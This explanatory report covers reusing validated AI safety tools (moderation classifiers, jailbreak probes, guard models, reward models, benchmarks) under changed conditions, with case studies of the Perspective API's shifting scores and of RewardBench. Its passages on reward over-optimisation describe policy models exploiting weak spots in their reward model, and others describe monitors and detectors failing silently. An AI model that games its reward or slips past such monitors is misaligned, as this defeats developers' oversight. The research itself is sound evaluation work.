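# Reusing Validated AI Safety Tools and Datasets Outside the Conditions They Were Tested For

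## What validation of a safety tool covers and how its conditions change

Companies that build language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use tools to make them safer or to measure how safe they are. Some of these tools filter what users write and what the models answer. Others supply training examples or test a new model before its release. A safety artifact is any reusable product of this work, such as a classifier, a dataset or a set of test questions. Its validation conditions are the conditions its makers tested it under: the data, the language, the kind of input, the version of the language model and the date. When another team downloads the artifact, or its makers keep it for their next model, they often rely on the old test result even though the conditions have changed.

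### The kinds of safety artifact

A safety classifier sorts content into categories such as harassment or self-harm. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a free one that takes a comment or picture and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, is a classifier that runs alongside a language model and labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe under a content policy, the deployer's written list of what it forbids. The application can block answers labeled unsafe.

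A probe is a small classifier that does similar work using a language model's activations or embeddings, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text, instead of the text itself. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations for 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, then used it to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse.

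Reward models and refusal data both shape a model during training. A reward model scores answers. For a question about an overdose, it should score a reply that directs the user to emergency help above one that guesses at a safe dose. Developers use these scores to select among another model's answers or to train that model, which is called the policy model during training (a term from reinforcement learning, unrelated to content policies). Refusal data are examples or pairs of answers that teach a model which requests to decline and how. One item might pair a request for help breaking into a neighbour's house with a polite refusal and a set of instructions, and mark the refusal as better.

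The remaining kinds are used for testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as 500 harmful requests scored by the share that a model refuses. A red-team corpus is a collection of prompts that people or programs wrote to provoke unsafe behaviour, such as the jailbreaks that users once posted and voted on at the website JailbreakChat. A judge is a language model or classifier that decides whether a tested model's answer was harmful, so that people don't have to read thousands of answers.

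### Why teams reuse them

The labelled cases needed to validate a filter are expensive. Suppose a team wants statistical proof that a filter's decisions are right at least 90% of the time, and the filter's true error rate is 5%. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Available Guardrails* that the team needs 179 labelled cases to have an 80% chance of obtaining that proof. A separate guarantee for each of fifty categories requires 450 cases per category, or 13,407 per category if the true error rate is 9%, just inside the permitted 10%. Few teams will pay to label that many cases again for every release.

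Teams also keep old artifacts because they want comparable numbers. A benchmark that changes with every model cannot show whether the new model is safer than the last. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes how the company measures talk of suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence, warns that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its tools evolve. Models are also released more often than artifacts are updated. The sample code in OpenAI's documentation uses its moderation service with GPT-6.2 Astra, while the company's information sheet of June 2026 still describes a moderation model from September 2024.

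### The measures, and what prevalence does to one of them

The false negative rate of a harmful-content detector is the share of harmful items it misses, and its recall is the share it catches. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models that monitor other models for misbehaviour, calls the two error rates the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

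Most detectors output a score, and users choose a threshold above which an item is flagged. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. A detector can have a high ROC-AUC and still perform badly at a particular threshold. On the model Llama 3, one detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had a ROC-AUC of 0.918 for one family of jailbreaks, yet caught only 0.2% of them at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The jailbreaks scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the highest-scoring few per cent, which determine the threshold.

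A detector is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Calibration can get worse while ROC-AUC stays steady. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In data from Great Britain and Ireland, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. ROC-AUC showed no systematic decline, meaning the model still ranked patients about as well as before, even though its average predicted risk had risen to almost three times the actual mortality.

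Precision depends on how common harm is in the traffic (its prevalence), as well as on the detector. For example, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate might screen 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful. It would catch 950 of those and also flag 990 of the 99,000 harmless messages, so its precision would be 950 out of 1,940, or about 49%. If only 100 of the messages (0.1%) were harmful, the same detector would catch 95 of them and flag 999 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to about 9%.

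Real prevalence can be lower still. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and at that rate the same detector would raise about 21 false alarms for every true one. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers, found that GPT-5.1 reaches a precision of only 4% if 2% of references are fabricated. A change in prevalence does not alter how a benchmark ranks such tools by detection and false positive rates. An old result is therefore safer to reuse for choosing the better detector than for predicting how many of its flags will be right.

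### Validation as a bounded claim

A test result for a safety artifact has the form "artifact A reaches score M on data D, with model version V, threshold t and date T", where V is the version of the language model that the artifact reads, trains or tests. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) comes close to this form. It names the artifact, the date and the test data, and reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds. This area is 0.950 for sexual content but 0.637 for threatening harassment. The document states that the evaluations "do not cover more recent datasets or models". It gives no result at a particular threshold, although developers must use one to block content.

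Van Calster and colleagues call a single validation study a snapshot of one place, one period and one population. Applying its results to a new setting requires further argument. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a performance claim needs stated assumptions connecting the evaluation data to future use, and that specifying a probability distribution for future conversations does not ensure they will follow it.

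Each kind of reuse alters particular terms of the claim. The date changes in all of them, so the table leaves it out.

| Reuse | Term that changes | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold from curated prompts, applied to real users' messages | D | The mix of harmless messages |
| Guard model in a new language | D | The language of prompts and answers |
| Probe kept after a model update | V | The activations that the probe reads |
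| Reward model used to train a model of another lineage | V and D | The policy model, and so the answers to score |
| Refusal data in the training of a later model | V | What the model already refuses |
| Benchmark, red-team corpus or judge on a new model generation | V, and D for the judge | The tested model and its style of answer |
| Score read as a measure of something wider | M | The meaning of the number |
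| Classifier upgraded behind an unchanged name | A | The scores to which users fitted their threshold t |

Lineage here means the base model and later training stages from which a model descends. A further weakness of benchmarks is that their items may have entered the new model's training data, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI foresees the case in the last row. It says in its documentation that it will continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation service, and it warns developers that rules built on the service's scores may need recalibration.

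The threshold is the validation condition that users most easily forget, because it looks like a setting of the detector but depends on the data used to choose it. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds so that detectors would flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. With these thresholds, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. The Dolly sample had only 200 prompts, but chance variation in a sample of that size could explain a rate of only up to about 9%. Resetting the thresholds on real-user prompts brought the rate back to near 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer jailbreaks, because part of their original detection rate had depended on allowing the uncounted false alarms. For the probe on Llama 2, average detection of jailbreaks fell from 95.4% to 70.5%.

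*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of probes and guard models, also found that ranking transferred better than the threshold when a probe was moved among 20 subject domains. ROC-AUC stayed at 0.79 or above for every pair of domains. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate in one domain gave a median rate of 7% in other domains, which is tolerable, but 26 to 31% at the 95th percentile.

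### Four ways the claim stops holding

Distribution shift is a difference between the data an artifact was tested on and the data it is now used on. If x is an input and y is its correct label, p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) describes how likely each label is to be correct for a given input. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), a survey of learning from data that arrives continuously, uses these terms to distinguish changes that require different fixes, and notes that these changes often occur together.

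**The inputs change.** The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays fixed. Statisticians call this covariate shift. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of prompts from 2023 and did not update it. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% because users had found new jailbreaks, although the definition of a jailbreak had not changed. A change in prevalence is also a change in inputs, as long as the policy gives every message the same label as before.

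**The right label for the same input changes.** This is a change in p(y|x), or concept drift, and for safety artifacts it usually means somebody rewrote the policy. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) added a clause that treats an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers not trained on this clause had recall about twelve points lower on it than on the clauses they were trained on. A third, WildGuard, had been trained on it and caught 91% of such cases.

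**A reused tool may not measure what its new users want to measure.** OpenAI warns in its documentation that a refusal can itself trigger a moderation flag if it discusses harmful content. A team that uses flags to count harmful answers will therefore count some good refusals as failures. Judges have a similar problem. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that the judge of the benchmark HarmBench had marked as harmful, and only three met a stricter test of whether someone could act on them. The Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, is the longest-running case of this mismatch.

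**The tool becomes an optimisation target.** A reward model that scores long answers slightly too high does little harm when it ranks answers that people wrote. If a policy model is then trained to maximise that score, its answers grow longer whether or not they improve. Using the reward model this way changes the answers it has to score, and the pressure toward longer answers lasts as long as the training does.

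### Why degradation can be silent

Silent degradation is a loss of accuracy that routine monitoring does not reveal. Ordinary software often stops with an error message when it receives an input it cannot handle, but a classifier returns a score for any input. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed in *Failing Loudly* that machine learning systems therefore "tend to fail silently". For example, several categories in OpenAI's moderation service, including hate, cover only text. The service returns a score of 0 in those categories for an image without text, and a developer who does not know this will read the zero as a clean result.

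Live traffic also has no labels, so someone must look for harmful messages among those a detector passed to learn how much it misses. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If 0.05% of messages are harmful, as in OpenAI's figure, a random sample would need about 200,000 messages to contain 100 harmful ones.

Teams therefore monitor substitutes, such as statistics on whether the inputs have changed. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), these correlate only weakly with loss of performance. For example, a fault that empties a whole group of data columns may do little harm, while a short delay in one other column does a lot. Input statistics also can't detect a policy change that leaves the inputs the same. Priye and colleagues simulated a mild change of this kind, and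 their monitoring detected only 11.3% of it within 2,000 checks.

Confidence scores are a poor guide to individual misses. Sandoval and Topcu found that a classifier confidently labeled the unsafe items it missed as "safe", and *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that confidence becomes meaningless once the embeddings a classifier relies on drift. Logs don't help identify misses either. A wrongly blocked user may complain, but a harmful message that gets through looks like any other passed message, and as Sandoval and Topcu point out, it doesn't change the number of blocked messages.

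Some shifts can be detected without labels. Sandoval and Topcu added new categories of harm to a stream of messages. A monitor that read the guard model's internal state raised an alarm in all 100 runs, as did a simpler monitor that compared the distribution of the guard model's scores over time. But the new material made up a median of 11.5% of the stream when the internal-state monitor reacted, more than 200 times OpenAI's estimate of the share of messages that show signs of suicidal intent. A sudden shift of that size is easier to detect than a change in the wording of a rare harm.

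It is hard to say how often AI failures stay silent. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) collected 36 publicly documented incidents and classed 19 as silent. All five evaluation failures were silent, with a median detection time of 30 days. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, and their median detection time was two hours. The sample is small and consists of incidents with documented harm. It cannot include failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the true share of silent failures may well be higher.

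## The Perspective API as a measure of toxicity, 2017 to 2026

The Perspective API (application programming interface) is a free online service that lets other programs submit text and receive a toxicity score. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Researchers soon used it for other purposes, from tracking incivility in politics to scoring the output of language models. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026. Because many outsiders tested Perspective under its new conditions, the errors caused by reusing it are unusually well documented.

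### What Jigsaw built

A large news site receives more comments than its moderators can read. In a 2021 announcement carried by SalesTechStar, Jigsaw described Perspective as scoring comments by their perceived impact on a conversation. The Perspective plugin for the forum software Discourse, for example, let administrators set score thresholds for warning users before they posted and for sending posts to a moderator. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026), a history and critique of the tool, lists the New York Times and Vox Media among its adopters. By 2021, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day.

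Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. The people who labelled the training data used a looser rule, which let them call a comment toxic if it met either condition. The link between rudeness and people leaving is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so toxic posts had apparently kept some readers engaged.

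Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for five narrower attributes, such as insult and threat. It scores a text without information about its author, its recipient or what came before. It also ignores everything after the first 501 characters, a limit missing from the published documentation. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a proportion found in few real collections of text. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean a chance of about 2% on a site where 1% of comments are toxic.

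A researcher who counts every text scoring above 0.5 or 0.7 as toxic needs to know what a Perspective score means, because the count depends on it. A moderator who reviews the highest-scoring comments first only needs the worst comments to be near the top.

### How it became a research instrument

Hartmann and colleagues searched three literature databases, followed up citations and found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 83 papers it served as a baseline, usually for comparison with a new classifier. Social scientists used it to measure online discussion in 50 papers. Developers and auditors of language models used it to evaluate models in 61 and to filter pre-training data, the text from which a model first learns, in 29. The other 18 were critiques of the tool. In the 140 papers that used Perspective to measure discussion, evaluate models or filter data, any error in its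 scores passed into the results. The real number is probably higher, since the search could not retrieve 57 papers. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) note in *Toxic Bias* that Google Scholar listed more than 1,400 documents mentioning the tool by January 2024.

Perspective was free, returned scores in a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and came from Google. Once the first benchmarks relied on it, later researchers also had reason to choose it because their results would be comparable with published ones. They could adopt it for all these reasons without validating it for the new purposes. The 83 baseline papers did not provide that validation either. Many measured its agreement with labels for offensive language or hate speech, which are different concepts from toxicity. Where the labels did describe toxicity, they usually came from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training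 data, so agreement showed only that the tool had learned the scheme.

### The same texts, scored again in 2023

RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues released in 2020, measures how readily language models produce toxic text. It relies on Perspective both to sort its prompts and to score the models' outputs. The benchmark uses 100,000 sentences from a corpus of web text, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, with each sentence split in two. A model receives the first half as a prompt and writes 25 continuations, which Perspective scores. Testers report results separately for toxic prompts, those Perspective scored above 0.5, and for the rest.

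Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, sent the same sentences to Perspective again in February 2023. They also rescored stored outputs from several published methods for making models less toxic and from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public comparison that then covered 37 models and used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The texts had not changed, so any difference in scores came from the tool.

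| Text | Measure | Published score | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, prompts | Number above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, prompts | Average score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, whole sentences | Number at 0.75 or above | about 25,000 | 5,228 |
| HELM, outputs of OpenAI's text-curie-001 | Share that is toxic | 10.7% | 9.0% |
| HELM, outputs of OpenAI's text-curie-001 | Rank by that share (1 = least toxic) | 35 | 23 |
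| Outputs of UDDIA, a detoxification method | Average of the highest score per prompt | 33.2% | 23.6% |

Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% fall in toxic prompts, although their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. Many of the largest changes were corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. Several prompts with unusual compound swear words, which the old version had missed, now scored as toxic. The newer Perspective was evidently more accurate on these examples, but an improvement in accuracy makes new scores unsuitable for comparison with old ones, just as a decline would.

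HELM had been public for only about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it in April 2023. It scored each model's outputs only once, when the model was added, so models added at different times were scored by different versions of Perspective. On HELM's main toxicity metric, the share of toxic outputs, rescoring changed the values of 13 models and the ranks of 24. The most recently added models kept their values, which is consistent with updates to Perspective being the cause. The changes in value were small, but models in the lower half of the table were so close together that a change of 1.7 percentage points moved text-curie-001 up twelve places. The least toxic models, most of them from Cohere, where the study's four authors worked, stayed near the top. Old scores were therefore much less reliable for choosing between two middling models than for finding the least toxic ones.

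### Mixing old prompt scores with new output scores

Most teams that test a model on RealToxicityPrompts score its outputs with the current version of Perspective but keep the published labels for the prompts, so their results combine two versions of the tool. The newer version rates about half of the prompts in the old toxic group as harmless, including the one about the football club. Models often continue these prompts harmlessly, which lowers the group's average toxicity score.

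Suppose a model produces something toxic for 60% of the prompts that both versions label toxic, 30% of the prompts reclassified as non-toxic, and 10% of the rest. Under the old labels, its rate on toxic prompts is about 45%. Under the new labels, the reclassified prompts leave that group and the rate rises to 60%. The rate on non-toxic prompts also rises, from 10% to about 12%, because the reclassified prompts lead to toxic outputs more often than the others in that group. The model looks worse in both groups although its outputs are the same. Pozzobon and colleagues found this pattern for five early language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. Toxicity was higher when they rescored both prompts and outputs than when they rescored only the outputs, especially on toxic prompts.

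A similar error affects comparisons between detoxification methods. The UDDIA paper took its results for older methods from a 2021 paper instead of scoring those outputs again. Newer versions of Perspective generally gave lower scores, so this kind of comparison unfairly favors the new method. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored all the outputs with one version, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods than it had in the published comparison.

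Users had little chance of noticing an update. Perspective had no public version number and offered no access to earlier versions. Jigsaw announced some updates in a Google group but warned that it couldn't announce all of them. Pozzobon and colleagues could measure the effect only because other teams had released their models' outputs along with the scores. They recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model.

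### German, Hindi and the threshold

Nogara and colleagues scored 2.7 million random tweets posted in eleven European countries between 2018 and 2021. Perspective's median toxicity score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries. To test whether people in German-speaking countries simply write ruder tweets, the team machine-translated 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The median fell from 0.132 to 0.012.

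Translation software may leave out swear words or soften slang, which would also lower the score. The team therefore compared how translation into English changed the scores of random samples of German and Italian tweets. The German tweets' scores fell by a median of 0.085, while the Italian tweets' scores hardly changed. Translating 10,000 Italian tweets into German and English gave similar results. Across some 12,000 Wikipedia pages that exist in both German and English, the German summaries also scored higher than the English ones.

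The distribution of the German scores also looked wrong. Scores in other languages formed a smooth curve, but in German more than 10% of all scores fell on just ten values, identical to eight decimal places. Neither umlauts nor particular words explained these peaks, and the researchers could not inspect the model to find the cause. The peaks appeared in tweets scored in September 2022 and again in Wikipedia summaries scored in late 2023. This error was easier to find than most because a histogram can reveal it without labelled data.

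For moderation, the size of the effect depends on the threshold. Nogara and colleagues simulated a site that removes every tweet above a given score, using 10,000 German vaccine tweets and their English translations. At 0.7, the threshold they cite as Perspective's recommendation, the site would remove ten times more tweets in German than in English. Across the range of thresholds, the median increase was about 430%. The study includes no human ratings, so it cannot establish how many of the German removals would be mistakes. It shows that using a single threshold can lead a site to moderate the same content differently in two languages that Perspective officially supports.

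Inconsistent scoring across languages is a particular problem for research that compares countries. Nogara and colleagues mention a study of the QAnon conspiracy theory on Telegram, which found German messages more toxic than English ones. Some, possibly all, of that difference may come from the tool. The tool can also score other languages too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A site with a threshold of 0.7 would remove only the English insult.

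### Using toxicity scores to measure incivility

Toxicity, hate speech and political incivility overlap but are not the same. Friends who swear at each other may get a high toxicity score without attacking anyone. A politely worded claim that some ethnic group is inferior is still hate speech. Some researchers use Perspective's narrower "identity attack" score as a stand-in for hate speech and state that the match is imperfect. According to Hartmann and colleagues, others use the toxicity score to study hate speech, incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning the difference.

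Gervais and colleagues tested one such use in 2025 by comparing Perspective scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of whether each tweet was uncivil. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and a perfect detector scores 1. For example, a detector would score 0.33 if two of every three of its flags were wrong and it missed two of every three uncivil tweets. Resetting the threshold cannot improve on this result, because it is already the best at any threshold, whereas resetting a threshold partly restored the performance of the jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues applied to real users' prompts.

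Published research on the same politicians has relied on this score. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2023) applied what they call a validated classifier to all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009, and found a 23% rise in incivility over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list the study among those that used the toxicity score without acknowledging the mismatch. The trend could still be real despite the score's poor accuracy on single tweets, because errors can cancel out in an average over a million tweets if they stay the same from year to year. But the score would also rise if politicians merely began to swear more, which is hard to rule out with an F1 of 0.33.

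Some evidence supports using averages. In *Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility*, Hopp, Vargo and colleagues (2020) asked people how often they were uncivil in political discussions online. Those who admitted to it also tended to post content that Perspective scored as uncivil. Two of the study's four authors, Lucas Dixon and Nithum Thain, had also worked on Jigsaw's early evaluation of bias in toxicity models. The study covered ordinary social media users, which is close to what Jigsaw built the tool for. American news is further from that use. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared Perspective's scores for news with human ratings of civility and judged the tool inadequate.

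Researchers can check whether Perspective suits their material before reusing it. The *Incivility Appendix*, a supplement to a study of debates in Canada's parliament, acknowledges that Jigsaw intended Perspective for online discussions, not political speeches, and addresses that concern in a section on the tool's validity. A few hundred hand-coded speeches or tweets are usually enough to reveal a mismatch as large as the one Gervais and colleagues found.

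### One tool as filter, labeller and grader

Developers of language models used Perspective to filter training data, train detoxification methods and evaluate the results, so the same error can affect all three stages. Perspective flags harmless text in African-American English too often. A developer who deletes flagged text from the training data, as researchers at Google and DeepMind report doing, therefore deletes a disproportionate amount of that dialect, and the model learns to write it less often and less well. Another team may then train a detoxification method on examples labelled with Perspective scores, which steers the model further from the dialect. A model that rarely produces the dialect gets fewer toxic scores on RealToxicityPrompts, which also uses Perspective, so its developer sees an improvement.

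Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. A different grader could have exposed the filter's mistake, but Perspective repeats it when used for both steps. The same applies to other text that Perspective flags too often, such as posts by gay and transgender people or slurs that a group has reclaimed. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Human ratings at the grading stage would reveal such errors if the raters knew the dialect or community.

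The individual links in the loop are well documented, but no one knows how much the loop as a whole has affected current models. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier work on the disproportionate removal of minority speech. They didn't trace an error through every stage, and they write that their claims about the loop rest on qualitative evidence and their survey of papers. The total effect would be hard to measure now because it would require training models on filtered and unfiltered data and using a grader other than Perspective to compare them.

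### The case for Perspective

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain the model, since slurs change and people invent coded terms to get past filters. A toxicity classifier frozen in 2017 would have missed more abuse each year, much as the jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged missed more attacks as new ones appeared. The updates helped moderators, but researchers needed continued access to the old version under its own name, which Jigsaw did not offer.

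Jigsaw also told the public more than its competitors. It published model cards (short documents on a model's purpose and test results), threshold guidance, training datasets and papers on the model's design. After finding the bias against sentences that mention a gay identity, it reported the failure and ran a public competition to reduce it. Hartmann and colleagues concede that this openness is one reason so many of the tool's faults are known, and that the amount of criticism does not show Perspective to be worse than products nobody can inspect. But important gaps remained. Jigsaw did not document who had labelled the data, so outsiders could measure a bias against a dialect but could not trace its cause.

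The available alternatives were often no better. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested hate speech detectors on a representative sample of one day's posts on Twitter. Hartmann and colleagues, who cite this test, report that Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still outperformed the academic models. A platform that automatically removed posts based on Perspective's scores would make many mistakes, but a social scientist who replaced Perspective with an academic classifier would, on this evidence, usually have got worse results.

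### Closure and the archive

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users migrate. Jigsaw had announced no change to that date by early December 2026. The announcement attributes the closure to advances in AI, falling demand for a standalone tool and Jigsaw's move to new challenges. Discourse staff have advised users of the Perspective plugin to move to another tool. Researchers continued to use Perspective after the announcement. A study published in May 2026 (Singh, Mondal and Menczer, 2026) used it to score posts from the 2024 US presidential election, and nobody will be able to repeat that scoring from January 2027.

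To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets with Perspective between 22 May and 28 August 2026. They obtained scores for 5,897,618 texts, or 95.7% of those they submitted. Most of the failures were texts in languages that Perspective does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The archive holds the scores for all six attributes, the time of each request and an identifier for each text. It does not include the texts, which users must get from the original datasets. RealToxicityPrompts is one of the datasets scored, so researchers can compare its scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026.

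The archive cannot score new text, so a team that tests a new language model on RealToxicityPrompts in 2027 will have old results but no way to produce comparable ones. Researchers also cannot use it to recover the versions of Perspective behind most published findings. The service never reported its version, so the time of the request is the only clue to which model produced a score. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines. They also set out ten requirements for a successor and find that no existing classifier meets even the two on versioning and stated scope. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for its competitions, so studies that switch to it will keep Jigsaw's concept of toxicity but cover seven languages instead of eighteen.

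## Reward models used to train models of another lineage

Researchers mostly used Perspective to score existing text, whereas developers use a reward model's scores to train the model that writes the text. Many teams download a finished reward model, chosen by its score on a public benchmark. That score is a good guide to how well the reward model will pick the best of several answers, but a poor one to how well it will work for training a model of another lineage.

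### How developers fit a reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the copy on preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt in which a person or another model has marked the better answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses two collections of preference data, with about 80,000 and 270,000 pairs.

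The usual method of fitting relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a labeller prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

For example, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 imply an 82% chance that the labeller prefers the first answer. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log P over the labellers' choices. In the example, this loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose the first answer and 1.70 if they chose the second.

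The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score of 2.0 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The preference data constrain the scores only for the kinds of answers they contain, and the reward model extrapolates when it scores other kinds.

### Selecting answers and training a model

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the application keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The language model does not change, so the reward model only chooses among answers that the language model would have written anyway.

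In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model changes the policy model. The policy model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. After thousands of such steps, the policy model writes answers that it would hardly ever have written at the start. Developers limit this movement by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

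reward = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy model gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the current model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the starting model. Best-of-N selection produces a KL divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), some policy models trained under a very weak penalty reached a KL divergence of more than 200.

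The usual result is called reward over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality people would see in the answers stagnates or falls. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyse it as covariate shift, since the answers change while human preferences stay the same. They show that even unlimited preference data on the starting model's answers may not prevent it. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly will fit them best on the answers it has data for, and that fit is generally not the best one for later answers.

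### High benchmark scores and poor training results

Testing a reward model properly requires training a language model with it and evaluating the result, which is expensive. RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) offered a cheap substitute. It measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score, using 2,985 prompts that cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

RewardBench became the most widely used ranking of reward models. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, found that about half of the top 30 entries in December 2024 were built on Meta's Llama 3 models. A team training a model from another family was therefore likely to end up with a mismatched reward model if it picked one from the top of the list. Ahrabian and colleagues also trained reward models from 40 base models, and the best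 alternatives to Llama of similar size scored 3 to 14% higher on RewardBench.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether RewardBench scores predicted training results. They had each of nine popular, high-scoring reward models score 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. They turned each reward model's scores into a set of preference pairs and trained a copy of the Llama model on each set, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a model to preference pairs without scoring new answers during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained copies and several unaltered models.

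Among these nine, the reward models that ranked higher on RewardBench tended to produce copies that ranked lower in the Arena. The copies' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, while the original Llama model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no measurable benefit. InternLM2-7B-Reward produced a better copy than the same developer's 20-billion-parameter reward model (1204 against 1173).

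The correlation rests on only nine reward models with similarly high scores, and it does not mean that bad reward models train good language models. Malik and colleagues also suspect that developers may have tuned their reward models to the benchmark, because scores on the old and new RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained. Frick and colleagues got better predictions from accuracy on fresh human votes, especially in each reward model's weakest categories. They suggest that a language model can exploit its reward model wherever that reward model is weak.

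### RewardBench 2 and best-of-N selection

Malik and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), built RewardBench 2 as a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". About 70% of the prompts come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, so they don't overlap with the tests used on trained models. In most domains the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench.

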